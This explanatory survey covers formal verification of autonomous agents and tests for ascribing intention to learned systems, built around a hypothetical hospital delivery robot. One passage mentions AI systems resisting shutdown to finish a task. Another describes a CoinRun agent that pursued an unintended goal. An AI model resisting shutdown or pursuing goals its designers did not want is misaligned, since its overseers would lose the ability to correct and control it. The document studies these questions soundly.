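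Adding physical detail can also make a check less thorough. If the model contains only a sensor that may or may not give an alert, AJPF tries both possibilities. If the model instead contains particular aircraft on particular courses, the alert may never occur, leaving the plans that respond to it unchecked. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models with different amounts of detail.

The most instructive result was an error in the Executive. One property required the Executive to eventually delete each belief about its fuel level, so that an old figure would not remain beside a new one. AJPF found a violation after 5 minutes 41 seconds and 28 states. The Executive received fuel reports at three points in a mission but deleted them at only two. With both figures stored, it might have approved a route that needed more fuel than the aircraft had. The programmers added the missing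 deletion, and AJPF then confirmed the property in just under two hours, over 365 states. The simulated flights had not revealed the fault because the virtual aircraft always had enough fuel.

### Choosing the least bad plan

In an emergency, every available plan may break some rule. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) proposes a framework for choosing among such plans. The framework assumes that an aircraft's normal operation is ethical. When something unexpected happens, a planning or learning system generates new options, each labelled with the ethical principles it would violate. A policy ranks the principles for that situation, and the agent picks the option with the least serious violations.

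Suppose a flood closes the hospital corridor and a planner offers the robot three options. Crossing the isolation ward risks spreading infection, asking a visitor to carry the medicine reveals a patient's details, and waiting makes the delivery late. For a routine painkiller, the hospital might rank infection as worst, then loss of privacy, then lateness, so the robot would wait. For adrenaline, it might rank lateness as worst, then infection, then loss of privacy, so the robot would ask the visitor. Unlike an agent with one fixed order of components, such as a BOID agent, this robot can change its priorities with the context.

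Dennis and colleagues show that their agent can be formally verified to execute the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs". *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier version of the work by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, states the result the other way round, saying that the agent behaves unethically only when it has no more ethical choice. The qualification about beliefs matters because the theorem still holds when the planner misses something relevant. If it overlooks that the medicine's label reveals the diagnosis, for example, asking the visitor appears to violate nothing, and the robot chooses it every time.

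### A robot that steps in unasked

An agent that only vetoes bad plans cannot rescue anybody. In 2019, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, described a robot controller that also generates plans of its own when doing nothing would let a person come to harm. The controller proposes tasks, and a separate ethical layer handles them in four steps:

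1. A simulator predicts how each task would turn out, for the robot and for a nearby person.
2. If the person would come too close to danger whichever task the robot chose, a planner adds three tasks, each of which sends the robot to a point on the person's path.
3. A decision module compares the simulated outcomes and chooses a task.
4. A recorder stores the options, the scores, the agent's beliefs and the rules it applied.

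The decision module applies Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics in strict order: keep the human from danger, obey orders, protect the robot. Two further rules can break ties. One favors arriving early and waiting if the human is far from danger, and the other favors a short walk if the human is close to danger, since the robot might fall over. Bremner and colleagues chose Asimov's laws because they are simple and well known, not because they think the laws suitable for real robots.

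Tests of the system used two small humanoid robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One robot stood in for the human, and one of the two objects in the arena counted as dangerous.

| Trial | Where the "human" was heading | The robot's objective | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Nowhere | The dangerous object | Went to the safe object instead |
| Obedience | Nowhere | The dangerous object, by order | Obeyed |
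| Rescue | The dangerous object | The safe object | Intercepted the human, then went to the safe object |
| Rescue against orders | The dangerous object | The dangerous object, by order | Intercepted the human first, then obeyed |
| Rescue with the tie-breaking rules | The dangerous object | The safe object | Reached the human's path early and waited there |

In the third trial, the simulator estimated travel times incorrectly and the robot approached the human from the side, but still intercepted them. With the extra rules, the robot had time to spare and intercepted the human directly on the path, but much closer to the danger. Each result is from a single demonstration, which Bremner and colleagues describe as representative of several trials. The trials show that the parts work together in a small arena where the robot can infer a person's destination from a straight line.

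The decision module has beliefs and rules but no goals, which Bremner and colleagues left out because the module does not aim at any particular outcome. The robot interrupts its own task to protect somebody, even though the module has no goal of protecting people. This apparent purpose comes from the order of the comparisons and the rule that activates the planner.

For the verification, Bremner and colleagues translated the decision module from Python into a form that AJPF can check, and let the environment return every possible result of comparing two tasks. They checked one property for each law. The first is that if the module chooses a task, no alternative would have kept the human significantly safer. (The terms in two of the three published formulas appear to be swapped, so the explanations in words are the better guide.)

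With two tasks, each check covered 1,192 states and took less than a minute. With three, Bremner and colleagues stopped the search after a week. Another property, that the module always chooses some task, failed quickly because the environment could report that the first task was better than the second, the second better than the third and the third better than the first, in which case the module chooses nothing. Once they ruled out such circular rankings, all the properties held for three tasks, with each check covering some 1.7 million states and taking about three days.

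The exhaustive search covered three tasks, but the rescue trials involved five. Bremner and colleagues consider three sufficient because the planner adds three tasks, but the module also compares these with the two that the controller had proposed. The same comparison rules would probably work for five tasks, but the search does not establish this. The three laws alone allow 27 combinations of results for one pair of tasks, 19,683 for the three pairs among three tasks, and about 200 trillion for the ten pairs among five, before excluding circular rankings.

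The proof also leaves out the thresholds that determine when an outcome is good enough. The module treats two outcomes as equal if both are good enough, so that small changes in the sensor data do not alter the robot's behaviour. A high threshold for danger to the robot makes it more likely to protect itself. AJPF received only the results of the comparisons, so the verification would have succeeded with any thresholds.

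An earlier attempt shows why Bremner and colleagues put the decisions in a separate module. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) examined a "consequence engine", which predicts the outcomes of a robot's options and removes the less ethical ones. They rebuilt the system in two purpose-built languages, one for the consequence engine and one for the robot's choice of actions, and checked it on a five-by-five grid. A probabilistic version of that model gave very different results from the experiments with the robots. Bremner and colleagues concluded that it is hard to extract an accurate model from decision code embedded in a larger program.

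Recent designs keep this separation. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes an architecture in which a BDI agent acts as a robot's safety function, and uses AJPF to check the agent against formal safety requirements. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends a Gwendolen agent for the robot's executive decisions, because AJPF can then check the code that will run on the robot instead of a translation. It also suggests stating the properties in ordinary language, so that people without training in logic can judge whether they match the requirements. In the hospital, this would help the nurses, who know the rules of the ward, check the engineers' formulas.

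### What a proof leaves open

These proofs establish that an agent chooses correctly given what it believes. Suppose the infection-control team withdraws the robot's clearance but the message never arrives. The robot enters the ward believing it has clearance, and the property from the start of the section still holds. Webster and colleagues likewise assume accurate sensors throughout their checks.

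A proof that an agent never does something wrong also doesn't imply that it does anything useful, since a robot that never leaves its charging bay satisfies every ban. The hospital could add the property that the robot eventually believes it has delivered the medicine, but that property fails if the environment can keep every route closed. The engineer then has to assume that some route opens, and the robot needs a plan for using it. The search can reveal that the robot has no plan for a flooded corridor only if floods are among the inputs and some property requires the robot to respond to them.

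The rules may also be wrong. Webster and colleagues point out that the Rules of the Air may be incomplete or inconsistent, and that good airmanship may sometimes require a pilot to break one. Asimov's laws don't settle which of two people to save when the robot can reach only one. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) ask what one should prove about an ethical machine. Some dilemmas have no agreed solution, and they argue that asking the people affected for their values is not enough to guarantee a correct system.

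Engineers can partly address the gap between an agent's beliefs and the world by monitoring the system while it runs. Bremner and colleagues describe a method in which an engineer writes down the assumptions about the environment once, and software turns them into both the inputs for AJPF and a monitor for the finished robot. If events break an assumption, the monitor detects that the proof no longer applies, and the robot can stop or call for help. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) more generally recommends monitors that observe the agent's behaviour and intervene when a violation is imminent, for cases where a full proof is not feasible.

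A monitor can work only with the signals it receives. It could detect that the robot has reported being in two wards within a second, but it can't distinguish a missing message about clearance from no change. Tests help here because they use the real radio and doors. The methods complemented each other in the aircraft project, where the simulator revealed the unrealistic turns that the model had allowed, and AJPF found the fuel error that the simulated flights had missed.

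Another way to handle the size of the search is to replace it with a general proof. *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) considers programs such as Isabelle and Lean, which check mathematical proofs step by step. One could use them to prove that Bremner and colleagues' module chooses correctly among any number of tasks, without listing the cases. But somebody has to construct the proof, whereas AJPF needs only the program, the property to check and the allowed inputs.

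### Asking the robot why

When something has gone wrong despite the checks, people will want an explanation. Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos, in *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents*, propose that agents that reason with goals and plans should have a duty to answer questions about their decisions. A simplified version of their formula, for a robot r that owes answers to a nurse n within five minutes, is:

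PREV(ask(n, r, q)) ∧ in_scope(q) → O(valid_reply(r, n, q) < now + 5 minutes)

PREV means that the action in brackets has just happened. The full version also specifies the language of the questions and how far back they may reach, which determines how long the robot must keep its records. Those records must include failures and the options it considered but rejected. The robot may discard anything it would never need to answer a question within the agreed scope. If a nurse had a right to ask about routes but not about battery management, the robot would have less to store.

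A valid reply contains an answer that follows from the robot's records, together with reasons taken from them. If one removes those reasons from the records, the answer must no longer follow. This excludes irrelevant reasons given on their own, but it allows some poor replies. The robot could give its entire record as the reasons, because nothing follows from what is left. It could also omit a reason that reflects badly on its decision. If its choice of the isolation ward follows only from a broken lift and a clearance together, "because the lift was broken" is a valid reply, although the nurse wanted to know about the clearance. Cranefield and colleagues accept that their definition doesn't settle which reasons to give, and expect the robot and the questioner to reach an understanding through further questions.

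They therefore want an accountable agent to do more than answer questions. It should know what others expect of it, be able to argue about its beliefs and plans, and change how it makes decisions as a result. If its actions affect people, it should also take account of their values. Michael Winikoff has already developed part of this, a formal way for programmers to ask a BDI program why it did or did not take a step and get the answer from a record of its reasoning. Questions about accountability are harder because people may ask them much later and see only part of the record, and because the effects of an action may be partial or slow to appear.

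Even an honest account of a robot's beliefs may not settle who is responsible for what it does. Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022), in *Responsibility of AI Systems*, imagine a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian hidden behind a building. The car may be excused because it did not know the pedestrian was there, but less so if it could have got this information from another vehicle or a camera on the building. If the manufacturer designed the car to put its passengers first, it is also unclear whether that preference excuses the car for not running off the road instead.

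Cranefield and colleagues suggest a question that suits such cases, "could you have performed X?" In the complaint about noise, the patients would ask whether the robot could have used the quiet passage. A complete log would show whether the robot considered the passage and, if so, why it rejected that route. If the robot never considered it, answering the question requires a model of what the robot was able to do that morning, which the log doesn't contain.

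## Causal and probabilistic tests: intention in learned agents

Suppose the hospital replaces its robot's BDI program with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights adjusted by training. The new robot delivers medicine reliably, but an engineer who inspects it finds no goal database and no stack of plans. A model checker can establish that a BDI program intends a delivery by looking up the corresponding entry. In the network, a formula such as I(deliver) has nothing obvious to refer to. This is a stronger version of the old objection to Rao and Georgeff's trees.

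Machine learning researchers have often avoided the word "intends" for learned systems. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, cite an account of manipulation in which a system acts "as if it were pursuing an incentive", and object that the phrase is unclear. They also consider BDI frameworks unsuitable for learned systems, because they usually take intention as primitive and do not combine easily with statistical learning. They propose instead that an observer ascribe intention to a system by working out what would change its choice.

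### If the delivery were certain anyway

The idea builds on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner formalise this with a causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. They add probabilities for what the agent is unsure of and a utility for each possible result, and assume that the agent maximises expected utility.

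Suppose the robot can drive fast or slowly. Driving fast delivers the medicine on time with probability 0.9 but makes noise. Driving slowly is silent but delivers it on time with probability 0.3. On-time delivery adds 10 to the robot's utility and noise subtracts 2. The robot drives fast because that has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, compared with 0.3 × 10 = 3 for driving slowly.

To find out why, the engineer recalculates the value of driving slowly, with some results replaced by those of driving fast:

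| Results carried over from driving fast | Expected utility of driving slowly | At least 7? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | No |
| Delivery | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | Yes |
| Noise | 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 | No |
| Delivery and noise | 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 | Yes |

If the delivery were equally likely whether the robot drove fast or slowly, the robot would have no reason to drive fast, so it intends to affect the delivery. If the noise were guaranteed at either speed, the robot would still have no reason to slow down. The last row also passes the test, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count only the smallest sets of outcomes that pass. Since delivery passes alone, noise is not part of the robot's reason for driving fast.

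When an agent has several reasons for an action, the test must consider sets of outcomes. Suppose one trip delivers medicine and linen, each worth 5, and the noise again subtracts 2, so the trip is worth 8. If somebody else brought only the medicine, staying in the bay would be worth 5, and the robot would still go. The same holds for the linen. If somebody else brought both, staying would be worth 10, and the robot would stay. It therefore intends both deliveries.

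A further step identifies the intended result as the best of those the agent considers possible, so the robot intends the medicine to arrive on time and not late. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use this step to explain why a surgeon who removes part of a cancer patient's lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the death that follows. They concede that "intends" is the wrong word when success is unlikely. People hope to win a lottery, and a doctor whose operation has a 30 per cent chance of success hopes to cure the patient.

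### Side effects, means and the choice of variables

This definition handles the side-effect problem better than the logics do. Suppose the robot has no quiet option and must either take the corridor, which guarantees both delivery and noise, or stay in its bay. Taking the corridor is worth 8. If delivery were guaranteed either way, staying would be worth 10, so the robot would stay. If noise were guaranteed either way, staying would be worth −2, so the robot would take the corridor. It still intends only the delivery, whereas in Ramírez Abarca's stit logic, closing the quiet passage made the noise intentional.

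Logical consequences also cause less trouble. If the engineer adds a variable for "delivery or flood" that has no effect on anything the robot values, guaranteeing it would not change the robot's decisions, so the robot does not intend it.

But the definition depends heavily on the choice of variables. Suppose the robot sounds its horn to wake a nurse, who then opens a door. If the model has separate variables for the nurse and the patients waking, the robot intends to wake only the nurse, but if a single variable covers everyone on the ward, it intends to wake them all. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same dependence in a version of the trolley problem, where a runaway trolley will stop before killing five people only if it hits a man on a side track. Someone who diverts the trolley intends to hit the man but not to kill him if the model separates the two events, and intends his death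 if it doesn't.

Under this definition, an agent can even fail to intend its own goal. Suppose a student studies to get good grades, which will get her a job. Studying lowers her utility by 1, and the grades and the job each raise it by 10. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would be too, and she would have no reason to study, so she intends the grades. She does not intend the job, because she would still study for the grades if only the job were guaranteed. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this result by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, which separates the value of the grades from their role in getting the job.

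The result also depends on which alternatives the engineer considers. In another example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man can save two strangers and ruin his new shoes, save one stranger and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. He saves one. If his choice is compared with doing nothing, he intends only to save that person, but if it is compared with saving two, he also intends to protect his shoes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the alternatives include the action society considers moral. This is sensible, but it means that two engineers with different moral views could ascribe different intentions to the same robot.

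They contrast their approach with Cohen and Levesque's logic, which has no utilities and cannot easily express what would have happened otherwise. The two approaches differ partly because Cohen and Levesque had a harder task, which was to explain how an agent stays committed to a plan over time. The causal definition concerns the intention *with which* an agent acts. Under this definition, a robot that recalculated everything at every moment would have an intention, even though Bratman thought that such an agent had no need of intentions about the future.

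### Influence models and instrumental goals

Ward and colleagues adapt the definition of intention to structural causal influence models, which have separate kinds of variable for chance events, decisions and utilities. These models can represent an agent that learns from rewards. The adapted definition compares the agent's policy, the rule that assigns a decision to whatever the agent observes, with alternative policies.

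They also correct what they see as a mistake in the earlier definition, using the example of a program that recommends videos and scores points when its user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program its best possible score. The rule that an agent intends the best result it considers possible implies that the program intends viewing *only* when the user falls asleep, although it has no influence over whether that happens.

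Ward and colleagues therefore ask in which circumstances an outcome gives the agent a reason to act. The robot might face any of ten equally likely mornings. On three it would deliver on time at either speed, on six only by driving fast, and on one at neither speed. Driving slowly has an expected value of 3 and needs to reach 7 to match driving fast. Guaranteeing the delivery on any four of the six mornings is just enough. A guarantee on the other four mornings would change nothing, so the smallest sufficient sets never include them. The robot intentionally causes the delivery on the six mornings when its speed makes the difference.

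An agent therefore intentionally causes an outcome only if, according to its own model of the world, its decision was an actual cause of that outcome. This is a reasonable account of bringing something about on purpose, but a less convincing account of what the robot was trying to do, because the robot cannot tell the ten mornings apart when it sets off. Even on a morning when driving slowly would have been enough, people would say it drove fast to be on time.

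The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, work the machine and avoid being switched off before it finishes. If any of these outcomes were guaranteed, the robot could skip that step, so by this definition it intends each of them. AI safety researchers call such outcomes instrumental goals, and worry especially about systems that resist shutdown because they have a task to finish.

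Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the model's graph contains a path from the agent's decision, through the outcome, to its utility. The same condition applies to instrumental control incentives, an earlier formal version of instrumental goals. An engineer can check for such paths before knowing any probabilities. If the robot's utility doesn't depend, even indirectly, on whether the visitor learns a patient's dose, the robot cannot intend for him to learn it. But a path shows only that an intention is possible. One such path runs from the robot's speed through noise to its utility, because noise lowers that utility by 2, yet the robot doesn't intend the noise.

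They also claim to capture commitment, on the grounds that a policy already fixes the agent's later decisions. This commitment is much weaker than Bratman's. A policy can include dropping the delivery whenever a slightly better errand appears, and nothing in the definition makes an intention resist reconsideration.

### Tests on behaviour

An engineer rarely knows a network's utilities or its model of the world. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural definition, under which a system intends an outcome if it changes its policy when the outcome is guaranteed. The requirement to use the smallest sets still applies. The hospital could guarantee that a nurse will deliver the medicine and see whether the robot slows down. It could also run the trip while building work is already keeping everybody awake. If the robot still drives fast, it was not doing so to wake people.

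The two definitions provably agree if the system responds optimally to every change and never switches policy without a reason. Real systems satisfy these conditions only approximately.

Ward and colleagues first apply their test to published experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level and collects a coin. An agent trained with the coin always at the far end kept running to the end when experimenters put a coin directly in front of it. Guaranteeing that it would get the coin did not change its policy, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for running. An agent trained with coins in many places went for the coin wherever it was, and by the same test it intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues note that checking every combination of outcomes is infeasible, so the first result does not rule out the coin as one reason among several.

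They then tested GPT-4, a language model (a network that is trained on text and replies to written prompts). They added a sentence guaranteeing some outcome to the prompt, and counted the reply as changed if its meaning changed.

| Situation | Added to the prompt | GPT-4's response | Intention ascribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who may be having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | It stops insisting on emergency help and recommends aspirin, barring allergy | That the user gets medical help |
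| GPT-4 has the goal of making the user say "banana" | The user mentions a banana | It stops hinting | That the user says "banana" |
| The same | The user mentions an apple | It keeps hinting at a banana | None about "apple" |
| A user asks for a translation of French instructions for making an explosive | The user already knows how to make it | It refuses, having translated them before | That the user learns to make the explosive |

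The last result shows a limit of the method, because GPT-4's replies alone do not settle which of Ward and colleagues' two explanations is correct. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with an explosive until the added sentence named it, in which case it did not intend to teach anybody to make one. Or the added sentence may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm, in which case the original intention may have been real.

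These demonstrations are hard to interpret because telling a language model about an outcome also gives it new words to respond to. They are early evidence that the definition can be applied to such models, but weak evidence about what GPT-4 intended. Later experiments give reasons for more caution.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), experimenters interrupted a model's written reasoning and inserted one sentence, leaving the task unchanged. In the critical condition, they inserted a statement that the action the model currently ranked second was correct. They compared the model's preferred action before and after the insertion in 201 cases where the inserted action differed from the one the model eventually took.

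| Probability the model gave its eventual action before the insertion | Switched to the inserted action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

If an unsupported assertion can change even a confident model's reply most of the time, then a changed reply after the model is told that an outcome is guaranteed is poor evidence that it intended that outcome. A fair test needs to compare this with the effect of a similarly worded sentence that guarantees nothing relevant.

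Training can make a model less likely to follow a wrong argument. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes a test on 400 pairs of actions from ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The experimenters gave the model a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action in each pair. The original model followed it in 81.75 per cent of cases, and the trained one in 28.25 per cent. The trained model's own reasoning also had some effect on its choices, since its accuracy fell from 86.5 to 80.75 per cent when it had to choose without writing any. That drop is modest, so the written reasoning is probably not a complete record of the model's intentions.

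Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, proposes testing whether an agent's action changes when the experimenter changes the information that should decide it, and stays the same when the experimenter changes an irrelevant cue. For the hospital robot, an order cancelling the treatment should stop the trip, but a change in the order's typeface should not. A test of intention should take the same form, though Jia explicitly makes no claim that the models are agents or that the test reveals a psychological state.

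### Degrees of intention

The tests so far give a yes-or-no answer. After an autonomous system has caused harm, investigators may also want to know how strong the evidence of intention is. The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) introduces two quantities for this purpose, agency and the intention quotient, and uses them to analyse the agent's behaviour in retrospect. The setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which the present state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state.

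A simple way to build such a pair of quantities is to compare what the agent did with the best and worst it could have done to make an event happen. Let p be the event's probability under the agent's policy, and let p_max and p_min be the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve. Then:

agency = p_max − p_min

intention quotient = (p − p_min) / (p_max − p_min)

Suppose the robot delivers the medicine on time with probability 0.9 if it drives fast, 0.3 if it drives slowly and 0 if it stays in its bay. Its agency over on-time delivery is 0.9, and its quotient is 1 if it drives fast and one third if it drives slowly. If the medicine would arrive on time with probability 0.9 whatever the robot did, its agency would be 0 and the quotient would be undefined, so its behaviour would be no evidence of whether it intended to deliver on time.

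Driving fast makes noise certain, and the other two options make none, so the quotient for noise is also 1. In this case, the robot looks as determined to make noise as to deliver. The difference appears only in other circumstances. If the robot can also deliver with probability 0.9 by taking a quiet passage, and does so, the quotient stays at 1 for delivery and falls to 0 for noise. Cano Córdoba's analysis therefore adds evidence from generated counterfactual scenarios to that from the original one.

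This approach doesn't require the investigator to know the robot's utilities, but someone has to work out how the robot would have behaved in each scenario. That is easy if the robot's policy can be run and hard if only a log remains.

### Learning inside a BDI agent

Engineers can avoid some of the work of inferring an agent's intentions by storing its beliefs and intentions explicitly and using learning only for particular tasks. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, review 98 papers that attempt this and sort them by which part of a BDI agent the learned component replaces. They found the papers by searching five bibliographic databases, inspecting the first five pages of results for each query, and following references from other surveys.

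Of the 98 papers, 81 deal with representing beliefs or with planning, and only seven deal with belief revision. Most of those seven turn sensor readings into beliefs without resolving conflicts between them. The review reports six papers on representing desires in its text but lists 15 in the accompanying table. No paper uses learning to generate the options from which an agent chooses its intentions. Half of the papers use language models, and 38 come with public software.

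These counts include many systems that nobody designed as BDI agents. Agiollo and Omicini count any system whose parts correspond to the architecture, so a language model that keeps notes about its surroundings qualifies as having a belief base. They worry about what they call eliminativism, where developers drop beliefs, goals and intentions from their designs because a language model seems to work without them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the BDI view among the ways of understanding what an AI agent is.

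The properties the hospital can prove about a mixed system depend on the job it gives the learned part. For example, a language model might read messages from the infection-control team and add an entry for the isolation ward to the robot's beliefs, while a verified BDI program does the rest.

| The language model supplies | What the hospital can still prove | What it can no longer assume |
|---|---|---|
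| Beliefs from a fixed list | The robot enters only if it believes it has clearance, provided the checker tried every combination of entries | That the beliefs are true or consistent with each other |
| A choice among plans that engineers have checked | Anything that holds whichever plan the robot selects | That it selects a suitable plan, or selects one in time |
| New plans while the robot is running | Only rules that a separate check enforces before each action | Results from a search that covered the original plans |
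| Beliefs, goals and plans as unrestricted text | Limits on the actions themselves, if other software enforces them | That a formula about belief or intention has a definite meaning |

In the first case, the model might read "not cleared until noon" as a clearance, and the robot would enter the ward without breaking the verified rule. A faulty sensor could cause the same result, but a language model can fail in ways that are harder to list in advance.

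Unstable beliefs can also undermine persistence. If the language model classifies the ward as reachable at 10:00, unreachable at 10:05 and reachable again at 10:10, a single-minded robot will follow its commitment strategy exactly and still behave as if it had none. Bratman's advice to settle matters in advance assumes beliefs that don't change without new information.

Agiollo and Omicini recommend pairing a learned component that proposes beliefs or options with a symbolic one that checks them. Such a checker could reject a plan with an action the robot can't perform, or a belief that contradicts a stored fact, but it can't detect a false belief that is consistent with everything else the system holds. They also point out that a network's output is uncertain, so an engineer has to decide how to turn an 80 per cent chance that the lift works into a belief. Entering it as a fact loses the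 uncertainty, and leaving it out can amount to believing that the lift is broken.

Some systems in the review limit the role of the learned part. In one, a decision tree suggests an action by adding a belief to a Jason agent, which may follow the suggestion or rely on expert-written knowledge. In two others, a language model turns a person's request into a goal, and the agent plans for it using only symbolic methods. These designs are the most likely to keep the guarantees in the table's first two rows.

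### Real states or useful predictions

Suppose a trained robot passes every behavioural test for intending to deliver medicine. Philosophers disagree about whether the intention is a real state of the robot or a convenient way to predict its behaviour. Nicholas Shea's *Representation and Agency* distinguishes two positions. Instrumentalists hold that representing a goal consists in showing a certain pattern of behaviour, a view often inspired by Daniel Dennett's idea of treating a system as if it were rational. Realists hold that it requires internal representations that the system uses in its calculations.

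Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition fits the instrumentalist view. Their subjective definition depends on what the agent believes and values, which a realist can take literally. The proof that the two definitions agree would make the choice between them unimportant in practice only for systems that respond optimally to every change. The experiments with inserted sentences suggest that language models fall some way short of responding optimally.

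Shea's argument concerns coherence. Someone who wants both food and the respect of friends has to weigh the two in a fairly stable way, or their actions will keep undoing one another. Instrumentalists get some coherence automatically, because without it there would be no pattern from which to ascribe a goal, but a system that meets the realist's conditions could have good representations of several goals and still switch between them at random. Shea concludes that realists should add mechanisms for coherence to their account of what makes a system an agent. He treats this as a matter of degree, and notes that people are often incoherent too.

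This requirement usefully supplements the causal tests, each of which concerns one choice. A robot that drives fast to save five minutes and then waits ten minutes at an open door could pass a test for each action separately. The requirement also leads, by a different route, to something that Bratman expected intentions to provide.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes another internal criterion, the ability to model the results of one's possible actions, and applies it to both artificial and natural systems. By this standard, Bremner and colleagues' rescue robot is a better candidate for agency than many systems with a stored goal, because it simulates the outcome of each task before choosing one. Chai and Railton (2026) use a broader notion, the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, and hold that current AI increasingly relies on systems that have this capacity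 to some degree.

In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026), Shea argues that living things and AI agents both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but that the purposes of present AI agents are externally imposed. Living things have their own purposes, which arise together with their goal-directed behaviour in a way that does not happen in current AI. Shea does not think biology is essential for this. He thinks AI systems could develop in that direction and sees "tiny hints" that they have started to, but he points out that people could instead choose to build more powerful tools and leave living things as the only source of purposes.

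This is compatible with most of the ascriptions above. The hospital's robot can intend to deliver medicine, in the sense that delivery explains its choice of speed, even though the purpose belongs to the hospital. Similarly, an employee can intentionally carry out a task for an employer's reasons, though the employee also has purposes outside work.

The CoinRun agent is a harder case because its designers wanted it to collect coins, but it learned to run to the end of the level. Nobody imposed that goal in the ordinary sense, since nobody wanted the agent to have it. Shea maintains that his distinction holds even when AI systems pursue goals that conflict with what people want, so "externally imposed" has to include goals that training produces by accident. A critic can reply that evolution also gave animals goals through a process they didn't control. Shea's answer therefore has to rest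 on how a living thing's purposes arise, not merely on whether they have an outside cause. The behavioural tests can't show whether a purpose is imposed, because a robot with its own purpose and one with an imposed purpose could slow down in exactly the same way on hearing that a nurse had already taken the medicine upstairs.
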